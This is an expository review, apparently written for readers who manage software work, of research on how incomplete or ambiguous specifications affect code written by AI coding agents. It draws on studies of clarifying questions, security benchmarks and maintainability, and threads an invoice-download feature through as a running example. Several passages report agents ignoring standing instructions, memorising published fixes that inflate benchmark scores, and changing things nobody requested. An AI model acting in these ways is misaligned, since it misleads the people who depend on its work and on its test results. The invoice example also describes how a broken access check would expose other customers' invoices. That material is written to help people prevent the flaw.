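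The changes broke previously working behaviour in eight of the 72 submissions: two in the group without a specification, two with the short template and four with the full one. From the reported averages, the groups lost roughly two, nine and four tests in total. Onagh and Nayebi conclude that full specifications made the damage less severe, though eight cases are too few to establish this. It is true compared with the short template, but the group without a specification lost the fewest tests, perhaps because it had the least working behaviour to lose.

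The overall scores after the change are more surprising. On a five-step scale of actual performance, the short-template group rose from 2.55 to 3.96, close to the full-template group's 4.13. The group without a specification reached only 2.33. Onagh and Nayebi do not explain the jump. The jump weakens their conclusion that a light structure barely helps, because the short template may have needed a second round of work before it helped.

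### How far to trust the experiment

The hidden tests drew partly on what Onagh and Nayebi call "plausible domain rules", meaning their own view of how such software should behave. Some failures may therefore reflect reasonable choices that differed from theirs. Real customers also have expectations they never state, so the tests are a reasonable model of real work. But the number of failures depends on the researchers' judgment, so the comparison between groups is more informative than the totals.

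The full template probably helped, but the statistical evidence is mixed and the size of the benefit is uncertain. In a direct comparison, the three averages differed by far more than chance is likely to explain (p < 0.001). In a second analysis, which adjusted for the task, the full template cut expected failures to an estimated 0.48 times the level without a specification (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.93). Correcting for multiple comparisons raised the p-value for this estimate from 0.029 to 0.205, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. The second analysis may have been too cautious, because it used a model for counts with no upper limit, although nobody could fail more than 33 tests.

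Onagh and Nayebi acknowledge that the templates changed how people worked as well as what they wrote. Half an hour spent thinking about edge cases might improve the code even if the model never saw the document. The model matters too. ChatGPT-4o was far behind the best models of late 2026, and participants used it in a chat window rather than as an agent that could explore files and run programs.

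### Whether newer models still need to be told

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a current model. The closest evidence comes from *ICAE-Bench*, in which Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote detailed requirements for 480 existing open-source programs and then removed some of the details. The tests stayed the same, so any difference in the results came from what the agent had been told at the start. Agents did best with the full requirements, and letting them question a simulated user closed only part of the gap. They usually reproduced the described behaviour but struggled with hidden constraints and boundary cases. Since many of the tests came from the original programs, this result depends less on researchers' opinions of what is plausible.

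The best models still often fail on paid work. Li and colleagues gave nine models 100 tasks modelled on real Upwork commissions worth at least $4,000 each, with a simulated client who knew all the requirements. After asking the client questions, GPT-6 Astra passed every test on 67 tasks, and the weakest model passed every test on 39. Some of Astra's 33 failures must be due to coding errors rather than omitted requirements.

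Telling a coding agent to think of edge cases itself does not replace a specification, because the instruction does not define the correct behavior in those cases. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) compared the two approaches using three Claude models, including Opus 4.8, each of which wrote tests and repaired its code until they passed. Tests drawn from a specification led to correct code 38 percentage points more often than tests the model devised after being told to probe edge cases and invalid inputs.

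Coding agents could find some of the missing information by searching better. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026) examined 200 agent-written tests that ran successfully but failed to expose some faulty versions of the program. At least 90% of them missed faults because the requirement left something unstated. In 120 cases, the missing information was in files the agent could have opened. In most of the others, it was only in the developers' own tests, which the researchers had removed.

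An agent may also notice an unstated requirement but not implement it. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, suggests two reasons. Test-based training rewards give no credit for untested behaviour, and the instructions built into agent tools often call for minimal changes. Different models can also misread a task in the same way, so their agreement is weak evidence that they have filled a gap correctly.

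Leaving out a detail is not always harmful. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) removed details from programming problems and found that this broke some solutions and repaired others. In one problem, a stated limit on input size had led the model to choose the wrong method, and it chose the right one once the limit was removed. The good and bad effects cancelled out in problems with rich descriptions. Such problems often repeat information in the text, the constraints and the worked examples, so deleting one sentence may leave the requirement intact. A short specification for a company's own software lacks this repetition.

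### Three gaps in the invoice download

The five lines the product manager approved for the office supplier's website leave out at least three things that matter to a bookkeeper. For each, the agent can make a sensible choice that passes every test but gives the customer the wrong result.

Suppose a customer returned a desk in March and got the money back. The database still holds the original invoice, and a separate record shows the refund. The specification requires "every invoice", so the agent includes the PDF for the desk. The customer's bookkeeper opens a valid invoice and enters a cost that was refunded. If the agent had skipped refunded orders, the bookkeeper would have a refund on the bank statement and no invoice to match it. Either version of the code would look fine to someone who did not know how the customer keeps accounts.

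Another customer mixes up the two date boxes, choosing 31 March as the start and 1 January as the end. No date falls within that range, so the software displays "No invoices found", as line 4 requires. The bookkeeper may conclude that the company bought nothing that quarter. An experienced programmer would probably have made the page reject the dates, but the specification does not require this, and a test for line 4 would pass.

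The hardest gap to see involves a building firm that opened a second account when it moved offices. The support staff know about both accounts and have always searched them together. The new feature searches only the account that the customer signed in with, which is a natural reading of "their invoices". The ZIP file arrives with the right names and PDFs, and nothing on the screen shows that half of the firm's invoices are missing. The manager's trial account had no refunds and no second account, so the trial could not have revealed the problem.

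The full template from the experiment would help with some of this. Its heading for edge cases might remind the manager of reversed dates. An invariant could state that the invoices in the file, less any refunds, must add up to the total in the customer's ledger for the period. A test of that rule would expose the refunded desk, and also the second account if the ledger covers the whole firm. But the manager would first have to know that some customers have two accounts, and perhaps only the support staff know that. Spending a day with them as they answer requests would probably reveal it. A later team at Brüel & Kjær discovered something similar by observing possible users of a portable noise meter. Lauesen and Vinter report that some of these people climbed chimneys with the meter and would have had to click through several dialogue boxes with one arm around the chimney.

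## How much harm does ambiguous wording do?

Ambiguous requirements made up only 8% of the recorded defects at Bosch, yet engineers have long treated ambiguity as one of the worst faults a specification can have. Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001) gave the usual warning that a customer and a developer can unknowingly read a requirement differently, and that the software can then fail disastrously. Researchers who later looked for such failures in real projects found surprisingly few.

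### Projects with ambiguous specifications

In 2009 a Dutch data-processing project collapsed after independent testers reported more than 100 problems serious enough to block acceptance. The contractor had spent over 40,000 hours on it, four times the estimate, and blamed ambiguous requirements for many of the problems. De Bruijn and Dekkers (2010) checked this claim in *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements*.

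The requirements were certainly ambiguous. Three experienced professionals who did not know the project read 102 of its 279 requirements and wrote down what they took each one to mean. All three agreed on only 36. For 25, no two of them agreed.

De Bruijn and Dekkers then traced 40 of the 109 most serious complaints about the software to their causes. They blamed ambiguity only if the software satisfied one valid reading of a requirement, the testers had rejected it because of another, and clearer wording would have prevented the disagreement. One complaint met all three conditions. It concerned a requirement that batch jobs finish "within a reasonable time frame", and the contractor spent about 550 hours speeding them up, roughly 2% of the overrun. At least 14 of the 40 complaints were about things that no requirement covered. The researchers had picked five of the 40 because they looked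 like cases of ambiguity, so the sample should, if anything, have overstated the problem.

The contractor had noticed from the start that the document was unclear. Its developers held workshops with the customer and wrote a detailed design before building the system. The testers had little contact with the developers and worked from the original document, but they usually understood it as the developers did.

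Philippo, Heijstek and colleagues (2013), in *Requirement Ambiguity Not as Important as Expected*, studied 40 projects at a large financial institution in the Netherlands. One of the researchers was Berry, who had co-written the 2001 warning. They used a program to count potentially ambiguous expressions, such as "appropriate" and "where necessary", and adjusted for the length of each specification. Projects with more of these expressions were no more likely to exceed their budgets. In a separate project, the researchers tried to trace 100 randomly chosen defects back to the requirements and concluded that ambiguity had not led to more defects in testing.

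The budget comparison is weak evidence on its own. Readers don't necessarily misread a suspicious word, and a project can stay within budget while building the wrong thing. With only 40 projects, the test could also have detected only a strong relationship.

In *The Prevalence and Impact of Persistent Ambiguity in Software Requirements Specification Documents*, a thesis that Berry supervised, Ribeiro searched three specifications for the kinds of ambiguity that readers tend to resolve without noticing. The specifications contained about one for every 15 pages, and the engineers had missed them. But none of those that the chief engineers reviewed had caused expensive damage, because everyone seemed to have read them the same way.

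Colleagues therefore have two protections against ambiguous wording. They often make the same guess because they know the same product and customers, and they can ask when they notice a doubt. De Bruijn and Dekkers suspected that ambiguity would do more harm in a document that looks good, because developers would question it less. Coding agents write tidy specifications, which readers could also question less.

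### Reading a sentence without its project

Frattini, who traced the requirements failures at Ericsson, also tested what happens when people have to interpret a sentence largely on their own. For *Applying Bayesian Data Analysis for Causal Inference about Requirements Quality* (2024), Frattini, Fucci and colleagues recruited 19 practitioners and six students. Each participant read four one-sentence requirements, adapted from a real specification for processing data from a Mars probe. They drew a domain model of each one, which is a diagram of the things the software deals with and the links between them.

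One sentence had no deliberate fault, one used the passive voice, one contained an ambiguous pronoun, and one had both faults. In the last, the software had to store a research object in a database "if it contains a CC license". Grammatically, "it" could refer to the object, its file format or the database.

The researchers fitted a statistical model to the diagrams and used it to compare each faulty sentence with the clean one in thousands of simulated cases. The ambiguous pronoun produced more wrong links in 44.6% of cases and fewer in 5.2%. The passive voice produced more wrong links about as often as fewer (11.5% and 10.5%), although style guides warn against both faults. Frattini and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which students misread 20% to 37% of ambiguous pronouns when translating requirements into a more formal notation.

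The design leaves some doubt about the cause, because only one sentence had an ambiguous pronoun as its sole fault, and that sentence may have been harder to draw than the clean one. Participants who knew more about the subject seemed to make fewer wrong links, but the data were too uncertain to confirm this.

Even so, the experiment is consistent with the project studies. Ambiguous wording can mislead people who have only the sentence to go on, while a team has other ways to work out the meaning. A coding agent given a short specification and no background is closer to the participant with one sentence than to the Dutch contractor with its workshops.

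### Ambiguous requests to language models

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, tested how language models handle ambiguous requests. They took 1,304 short Python tasks from two public collections, HumanEval and BigCodeBench, and had a model rewrite each task in four ways. The rewrites introduced a word with two meanings, a sentence with two grammatical structures, a phrase with two meanings, or a missing detail. For example, a request to remove "duplicate occurrences" from the list 1, 2, 2, 3 could produce 1, 2, 3 or 1, 3. People checked every rewrite for 328 of the tasks, but not for the other 976.

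Six models, released between March 2023 and January 2025, each wrote five programs per description. The share of programs that passed the original tests fell by an average of 7.2 percentage points when the description was ambiguous. Much of this drop comes from GPT-4, which lost between 27 and 32 points on the BigCodeBench tasks for every type of ambiguity, while the other models rarely lost more than ten. A loss this uniform suggests a problem with the way GPT-4 ran on those tasks. Without GPT-4's BigCodeBench results, the average loss is about 4.4 points.

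The tests accept only the original reading, so the loss reflects how often a model's reading differed from the writer's intention. Some of those intentions were impossible to guess. One description specified the product of a number's digits, while the original specified the product of only the odd digits. This is an omission, though Yang and colleagues call it vagueness. The models still followed the intended reading for most of the tasks they could already solve, much as Ribeiro's engineers did.

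Ambiguity also made the programs disagree more often. On the HumanEval tasks, two GPT-4 programs for the same task behaved differently on at least one test 28% of the time when the description was ambiguous, compared with 14% when it was clear.

### When every attempt agrees

Some researchers have built tools that ask a model for several programs from the same description, run them on the same inputs and treat the description as unclear if the results differ. This method misses an unclear description if the model makes the same wrong guess every time. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) measured how often this happens.

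They used three collections of Python tasks: MBPP (378 beginners' problems), HumanEval, and LiveCodeBench (harder problems from programming competitions). For each, they used versions that other researchers had deliberately made unclear. The table gives their results for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The last column is the share of unclear tasks on which ten programs all behaved the same way, whether right or wrong.

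| Tasks | Correct with original description | Correct with unclear description | All ten programs alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 79.7% | 44.0% | 59.8% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 79.7% | 39.1% | 66.1% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 79.7% | 12.9% | 64.6% |
| HumanEval, underspecified | 92.9% | 87.9% | 86.6% |
| LiveCodeBench, underspecified | 30.8% | 28.5% | 50.0% |

Ambiguity did much more harm on MBPP than in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. The losses on HumanEval and LiveCodeBench were small, which Richter and Papadakis attribute to the sample inputs and outputs in the task descriptions. An example can rule out a reading that the wording allows. This suggests that a product manager could prevent many misreadings by adding a few worked examples to a specification, although the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

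Across the three models, all ten programs agreed but were wrong on 23% to 55% of the unclear MBPP tasks, compared with about 10% of the original tasks. One original task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers with text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the tests required the largest whole number. Because the programs agreed, comparing them would not have raised doubts about the description.

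Ten matching programs do not prove that a task has only one reading. If a model adopts a different reading with probability p, the chance that ten independent attempts all miss it is (1 − p)^10, or about 5% when p is 0.26. Ten matching programs therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only those readings that the model would choose more than about a quarter of the time. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 programs per task. Richter and Papadakis estimate that this would cost over $391 for the MBPP tasks, compared with about $13 for ten programs each. Generating more programs would not reveal a reading that the model never adopts.

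The best models of late 2026 are much stronger than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and may be better at guessing what people usually mean. But if a sentence fits two readings equally well, a more capable model still has to find the answer in the project's files or ask.

### Whether models ask

Early tests found that models usually did not ask about unclear requirements. *HumanEvalComm* (Wu and Fard, 2024) altered HumanEval problems to make them ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete, and more than 60% of the models' responses contained code instead of a question. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave agents unclear bug reports from real software. The agents seldom asked for help unless their instructions encouraged it, even though talking to a simulated user improved their results by up to 74%.

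Part of the difficulty is knowing when a question is worth asking. When Yang and colleagues asked models directly whether a requirement was ambiguous, about half of the warnings were about the original, clear requirements. Claude 3.5 caught nearly every ambiguous requirement, but its score was close to what flagging everything would have earned. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been justified, since Richter and Papadakis found flawed descriptions even among the unaltered MBPP tasks. Still, a manager who gets a question about every line will probably stop reading the questions carefully.

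Richter and Papadakis also simulated asking questions more selectively. GPT-4.1-mini wrote ten programs and generated a question only if the programs behaved differently. Another model with access to the intended behaviour answered it. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, this raised the share of correct results from 36% to 51%, compared with 76% for the original descriptions. Depending on the collection, 11% to 50% of unclear tasks ended in wrong code with no question asked.

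Asking questions did not always help either, because the model based them on differences between its own programs. If two programs both misunderstand the task but treat an empty list differently, the model will ask about empty lists, get a correct answer and still build the wrong program.

Newer agents can make good use of a conversation, as GPT-6 Astra did on Li and colleagues' freelance tasks. But their simulated client was always available, so we can't infer from the result how often an agent would interrupt a busy manager on its own initiative. Spec Kit's "clarify" command removes the need for that initiative, but GitHub's shorter path omits the command.

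### How often real requests are unclear

In most of these experiments, researchers made the descriptions unclear on purpose. SWE-bench, a widely used test of coding agents, instead uses real issue reports from open-source Python projects. Each task gives an agent one report and checks the agent's changes with tests based on the project's own fix.

In 2024 OpenAI had 93 professional developers review 1,699 of these tasks. They flagged 38.3% for underspecified descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid solution. Three developers rated each task and OpenAI kept the most severe rating, which raised both figures. Issue reports are also often written for maintainers who know the code and can ask questions, so 38.3% is not an estimate of how often specifications written for an agent are underspecified.

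OpenAI used the review to select 500 tasks it considered sound, which became SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 it stopped using this version too, because models had seen some of the problems during training and many of the tests were still unfair. OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found faulty tests in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular implementation, while others checked for functions the description didn't mention.

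These 138 tasks were chosen because they were likely to have problems, but even if all the others were sound, the faulty ones would make up about 16% of the 500. Developers had approved the faulty tasks after reviewing their descriptions specifically for clarity, but a description can be clear and still omit something that its tests require.

### Three doubts about one line of the invoice download

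Under line 2 of the product manager's specification, when a customer chooses a start and end date, the system must include "every invoice from that period". A bookkeeper who asks for 1 January to 31 March could get different files depending on how the agent interprets those words. The table shows an ordinary test that would pass under either interpretation and an invoice that would reveal the difference.

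| What the line leaves open | Test that passes either way | Invoice that reveals the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the issue date or the payment date counts | An invoice issued and paid on 15 February | Issued on 20 March and paid on 9 April |
| Whether the period includes the end date | An invoice issued and paid on 15 February | Issued and paid at 14:20 on 31 March |
| Which time zone sets the date | An invoice issued and paid at noon on 15 February | Issued and paid in Berlin at 00:30 on 1 April, when it is still 22:30 on 31 March in UTC |

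Testing the last day of the period may not settle whether the end date counts. Suppose the agent adds a test invoice dated 31 March without giving a time, and the database stores it as midnight at the start of that day. Code that counts everything up to and including that midnight will pass the test but leave out every real invoice the company issues during the day.

Even a more careful test could miss the difference between issue date and payment date. An agent that reads "from that period" as "paid in that period" would expect the download to leave out the invoice from 20 March, so a test it wrote for this case would pass and confirm its reading. The manager's trial download would not reveal the difference either if every order on the trial account was paid for at checkout, because the two dates would always match.

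Together, the three ambiguities allow eight versions of the feature. Running the agent ten times might produce the same version each time, probably the one that uses the issue date. That would suit a bookkeeper who records a cost when the invoice arrives, but not one who records it when the money leaves the bank. Support staff used to handle this by email, where they could see what a customer wanted the invoices for, or ask.

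The manager could remove all three doubts by rewriting the line as "every invoice whose printed date is the start date, the end date or any day in between." The printed date is the issue date and is already on the PDF, so the code doesn't need to convert it between time zones.

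## What happens to security, speed and maintainability when nobody specifies them?

The rewritten line 2 settles which dates count, but the manager's specification still doesn't cover how the server should protect one customer's invoices from other customers, how long a large download may take, or how easy the feature should be to change next year. Engineers call these requirements non-functional because they concern qualities of the software rather than a single function.

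People leave these requirements out for several reasons. Security, speed and maintainability apply across features. A rule that customers see only their own data, for example, has to hold on the invoice page, in the search box and behind every emailed link, so it has no obvious place in any one feature's specification. These qualities are also hard to measure. A useful speed requirement needs a time limit, a workload and a description of the computer, and few people can state in advance what would make code easy to change. A vague requirement can cause trouble, as it did for the Dutch contractor whose batch jobs had to finish "within a reasonable time frame". Clients could often leave these requirements unstated because experienced programmers checked permissions and avoided slow methods out of habit.

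### Who used to supply these qualities

Ameller, Ayala Martínez and colleagues interviewed 13 software architects, the engineers who decide how the parts of a system fit together, for *Non-functional requirements in architectural decision-making*. The architects often had to work with incomplete or badly stated non-functional requirements. According to a summary on the blog Modeling Languages, the architect, not the client, usually defined these requirements. Projects hardly ever documented them and did little to check that the software met them. Clients took more care over the qualities that mattered most to their business.

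The label "non-functional" may contribute to the neglect. *Are "Non-functional" Requirements really Non-functional?* (2016) classified 530 requirements with this label from 11 industrial specifications and found that most described something the system does. For example, locking an account after five wrong passwords is a security measure, but a tester can check it as easily as a login button. Engineers could therefore specify and test many of these requirements like any other.

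Teams that release software in small, frequent updates face a similar problem. *The Lack of Shared Understanding of Non-Functional Requirements in Continuous Software Engineering* (2020) attributes a large proportion of their rework to avoidable misunderstandings. It treats others as unavoidable, since people learn some of what they need only by building the software.

Other researchers found less cause for concern. The interviews in *A qualitative study on non-functional requirements in agile software development* did not confirm that practitioners saw non-functional requirements, such as security and speed, as a problem, because practitioners had developed their own ways of handling them. Poort, Martens and colleagues (2012) surveyed architects for *How architects see non-functional requirements* and found that these requirements did not harm a project's success as long as the architect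 knew they were important. The exception was software that the business needed to be easy to modify.

These findings are compatible. A thin document did little harm when somebody on the project knew which qualities mattered and had the authority to act. A product manager who approves an agent's draft may have no such colleague.

### Instructions written for agents

Many projects keep a file of standing instructions, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which a coding agent reads at the start of each session. This file would be a natural place to state quality requirements, such as security, once for every feature. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,303 of these files from 1,925 public repositories and sorted their contents into 16 types of instruction. Test procedures appeared in 75.9%, implementation details in 70.8% and architecture in 68.1%. Only 14.8%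 covered security and 14.5% covered performance.

Some of the other projects may have put their security rules in a separate policy or an automated check, and a small tool that handles no private data may need few such rules. But the percentages don't measure how precise the instructions were, and a vague line about performance may not help much.

Agents don't follow every instruction in the file, either. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared instructions from such files with 6,541 sets of changes that agents had made in real projects. The agents complied more often than not, but they followed some instructions consistently and others almost never.

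### Code that works and can be attacked

Researchers measure how secure code is when nobody asked for security by running two sets of hidden tests on the same code. Functional tests check that it does what the task described, and security tests attack it. In *BaxBench* (2025), which has 392 tasks that involve building the server side of a web application, roughly half of the programs that passed the functional tests were open to attack.

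Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, tested newer agents on tasks that never mention security. They started from 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the code around each one and asked an agent to write it again. They made three tasks of increasing size from each vulnerability: a function, a whole file and a larger part of the project. The instructions described the required behaviour in detail but neither hinted at the vulnerability nor steered the agent towards it.

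The six agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks, but code that was both working and secure for 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of working and secure code. No agent secured all three versions of a task for more than about 12% of the vulnerabilities, so an agent that avoided a flaw once did not reliably avoid it again.

One task was to rebuild a feature that imports YAML data, a common text format, from an uploaded archive. The specification required the agent to parse the files but left the method open. Kimi K3 wrote 33 checks, fixed a fault with corrupt archives and passed all 14 functional tests. But it failed all four security tests because it used the YAML reader's default mode, which lets an uploaded file control which parts of the program are loaded. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the reader's safe mode and passed all the tests.

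The share of attempts that were both working and secure varied greatly with the type of flaw. The table gives this share across all six agents.

| Type of flaw | What secure code has to do | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Stay within the memory reserved for the data | 34.3% |
| Injection | Prevent input from running as a command | 23.9% |
| Access control | Refuse people who lack permission | 18.3% |
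| Server-side request forgery | Refuse to contact forbidden addresses for a user | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | Withhold data that the user should not see | 0.7% |

The last figure is one success in 144 attempts, although these came from only eight vulnerabilities. Wu and colleagues point out that defences such as memory checks are part of writing code well, so a good agent includes them without being asked. The defences at the bottom of the table depend on a policy that the specification never states, such as which data is private. An agent may guess this, but the owner of the data has to decide it.

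Every task came from a place where an earlier version of the software had been vulnerable, and the selection favoured large projects and complicated repairs. These percentages therefore do not measure how often agents write insecure code in ordinary work, and they cannot show that agents do worse than human programmers.

Finished applications have similar flaws, however. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) audited 200 publicly accessible web applications written almost entirely by Claude Code or Lovable, another coding tool. They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities and found at least one in 91% of the applications. They rated about two thirds of the vulnerabilities critical or high in severity. Broken access control was among the main problems. One application exposed a large amount of information about a healthcare provider's customers. The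 audit did not include applications written by people for comparison, so it shows that vulnerabilities are common in agent-written applications but not that agents introduce more of them than people do.

### Another customer's invoices

Broken access control could also be the most serious fault in the invoice download. Suppose the web page sends the server a start date, an end date and the customer's account number. The server checks that the visitor has signed in, but not that the account is theirs, then collects the invoices for that account and period. A bookkeeper with account 5107 changes the number in the browser's address bar to 5108 and receives a link to another company's invoices, including the prices it pays.

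The word "their" in line 1 arguably forbids this, but the agent's test for line 1 would probably sign in as customer 5107 and request customer 5107's invoices. That test would pass whether or not the server checks that the two customer numbers match. The manager's trial used a single account, so it could not have exposed the flaw either.

Fixing the code takes one comparison. Alternatively, the server can ignore the number in the request and look up the account from the sign-in. Testing the fix takes a second account: sign in as 5107, request the invoices of 5108 and expect a refusal. The manager could ask for this with a sixth line:

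6. The system shall refuse any request for an invoice that does not belong to the signed-in customer's account.

The rule must also cover the emailed links. If the links end in consecutive numbers and the server does not check who opens them, a customer can reach other people's ZIP files by increasing the number in their own link.

The building firm with two accounts wants to download all its invoices together, but line 6 would block half of them. The company still has to decide who may see both accounts and how the system will check this.

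A capable agent may well add the ownership check without line 6, because omitting it is one of the best-known flaws in web software. But a manager who looks only at the five original lines and their passing tests cannot tell whether the agent added it.

### Asking for secure code

The simplest remedy is a general instruction to write secure code. Wu and colleagues repeated their tests with four agents after adding one sentence to every task, asking for secure code free of plausible vulnerabilities. The table shows how often the code both worked and was secure.

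| Agent | Security not mentioned | One-sentence reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

When reminded to write secure code, three of the four agents improved a great deal, and the share of working code hardly changed. These three could evidently write more secure code than they had without the reminder. But even GPT-5.6 Sol still failed more than half of the tasks. The reminder, which didn't specify which data to withhold, did almost nothing to prevent information exposure or server-side request forgery.

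Older models had gained much less from such instructions. In *Broken by Default* (2026), telling five models to follow security best practices reduced the share of vulnerable programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on SusVibes, a set of 186 feature requests based on past security repairs. With a general security reminder in the prompts, Claude 4 Sonnet wrote working code for 57.0% of the tasks and code that was both working and secure for 11.8%. Naming the exact type of weakness raised the share of working, secure code only to 15.1%, or six more tasks, while the share of working code fell slightly.

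Detailed security requirements can work better than a general request. *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code* (2026) asked models to build login systems. Asking for a "secure and clean" system helped modestly, whereas a prompt based on guidance from NIST, the American standards institute, clearly improved password rules and timeouts. The systems still had gaps in how they protected a user's session after login.

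*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) tested a fixed paragraph of security requirements on a larger scale. The paragraph listed specific protections, including the rule missing from the invoice specification that users may act only on their own resources. Two agents each built 100 small web applications twice, once with the paragraph and once without. Automated scanners reported 35% fewer security problems in the applications built with the paragraph.

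Most of that reduction came from settings that a scanner can detect from outside, such as missing security headers. It is weak evidence that the agents enforced the rule about users' own resources, because a scanner has no information about which user owns which resource. Andročec also counted reported problems without confirming that an attacker could exploit them.

The paragraph had the unwelcome side effect of roughly doubling the average number of outside software packages that an application declared, from about three to more than six. In 38 matched pairs built from specifications that described applications without user accounts, 36 applications with the paragraph included a package for logins or sessions, compared with 17 without it. The agents had apparently treated some of the protections as features to build.

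Extra packages can introduce their own flaws. High-severity warnings about packages rose from 198 to 344 across the experiment, while those about the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54. Andročec traced the increase to a few packages and found that applications using alternatives with the same functions had no such warnings. Only 12 applications used the alternatives, and the agents chose the packages freely, so the comparison needs a controlled test.

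Security requirements can also stop some features from working. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) supplied explicit requirements for BaxBench tasks. When a model wrote the code in one step, 86% of its working programs resisted every attack, compared with 65% when the prompt did not mention security. Yet the number of programs that were both working and secure rose only from 17 to 18 out of 28. When an agent wrote the code, the number of working, secure programs fell slightly in both web frameworks tested. The samples are too small to establish a trade-off, but they show that a high security rate among working programs can be misleading because it leaves out programs that no longer work.

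### Whether newer models do better

Endor Labs, which sells security tools for AI-written code, regularly runs SusVibes tasks on new agents. The older results below come from its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, and the three newest come from Haynes (2026), *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*. The last column is the secure share divided by the working share.

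| Model and agent tool | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-Agent | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Cursor | 84.9% | 11.2% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5, Cursor | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

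Progress has been rapid, but models that are good at writing working code are not necessarily good at writing secure code. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 completed the same share of tasks, yet GPT-5.5 produced secure solutions more than twice as often. Even Claude Fable 5.1 left the known flaw in 89 of the 156 solutions that passed the functional tests.

The prompts told every agent to follow security best practices, so these results do not show what the models would do without that instruction. The tool around the model also affects the score. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reports that 29% of Claude Fable 5's solutions in Cursor were working and secure, while Endor Labs' score for it in Claude Code was 19.6%. Some models have also memorised the published fix from training. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) says the scores exclude solutions that Endor Labs confirmed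 as memorised or copied. This exclusion lowered Claude Opus 5's secure score by 14 points and Claude Fable 5.1's by about four.

One of Claude Fable 5.1's successes resembles the invoice problem. In Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices, anybody on the network could read an error log that might contain private data, because the server delivered it as an ordinary file and didn't check for a login before delivering those. Claude Fable 5.1 read the code that handles logins and files before editing anything, noticed the gap and made the log require a login. No other agent that Endor Labs had tested solved this task securely.

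How an agent works may matter as much as what it knows. *SecureVibe* (2026) compared records of agents' work and found that agents that wrote insecure code were less likely to plan and test for security requirements the task left unstated. Training on explicit planning and testing steps improved the results.

### Speed on a large account

Slow code can pass functional tests too, because most of those tests use small amounts of data. Wu and colleagues had experts examine 20 failed attempts by each agent. Qwen3.8-Max's attempts failed mostly because of problems that appear when a program runs. These included deadlocks, in which parts of a program wait for each other forever, and methods whose running time grows with the square of the input size, so that ten times as much data takes about a hundred times as long. This agent tended to write code first and run it later.

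Suppose the agent's code for the invoice download loads every PDF into memory before it writes the ZIP file. The manager's trial account has 12 invoices of 200 kilobytes each, which take up 2.4 megabytes. A supermarket chain with 20,000 invoices would need 4 gigabytes. If the server has less memory free than that, the download fails and may crash the rest of the website. The better version adds one PDF at a time to the ZIP file, but both versions pass all the tests the agent wrote from the five lines.

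A requirement that "the download shall be fast" would not have prevented this, because the download was fast for the manager. A tester could check a requirement that a request for 20,000 invoices must finish within ten minutes and use no more than 500 megabytes of memory. Whoever writes that requirement has to know how large the biggest customers are, which the agent might find in the database if it has access and looks there.

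### Code that somebody has to change later

Maintainability, the ease with which people can understand and change code, is even harder to test, because poor structure causes problems only when somebody next changes the code. Voria and colleagues cite studies in which agent-written code passed every test but was poorly structured or broke the project's conventions, and in which maintainers had to substantially revise agents' contributions before accepting them.

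Functional tests can also make written guidance look useless. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran two agents on real tasks with and without the project's standing instructions and found no measurable difference in how often their code passed the tests. Maintainers who judged their instructions this way might delete the lines about structure and naming, even though those lines were unlikely to change a test result.

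When the agent builds the invoice download, the website already has a function that decides which invoices belong to an account. Instead of reusing it, the agent writes a second version for the ZIP file. Both versions return the same invoices on release day. Six months later the company lets firms link their accounts, and another agent updates the original function. The invoice page now shows the building firm the invoices from both linked accounts, but the ZIP file still contains invoices from only one.

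The manager would have needed to know the existing function was there to require the new feature to use it. A programmer reading the code would probably have noticed the duplicate, but the manager had no reason to look for one.

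## Do coding agents stay within what was specified?

The duplicate function was a poor way to build something the manager had asked for. Agents can also change things nobody mentioned, ignore written instructions, or leave the code and the specification inconsistent with each other.

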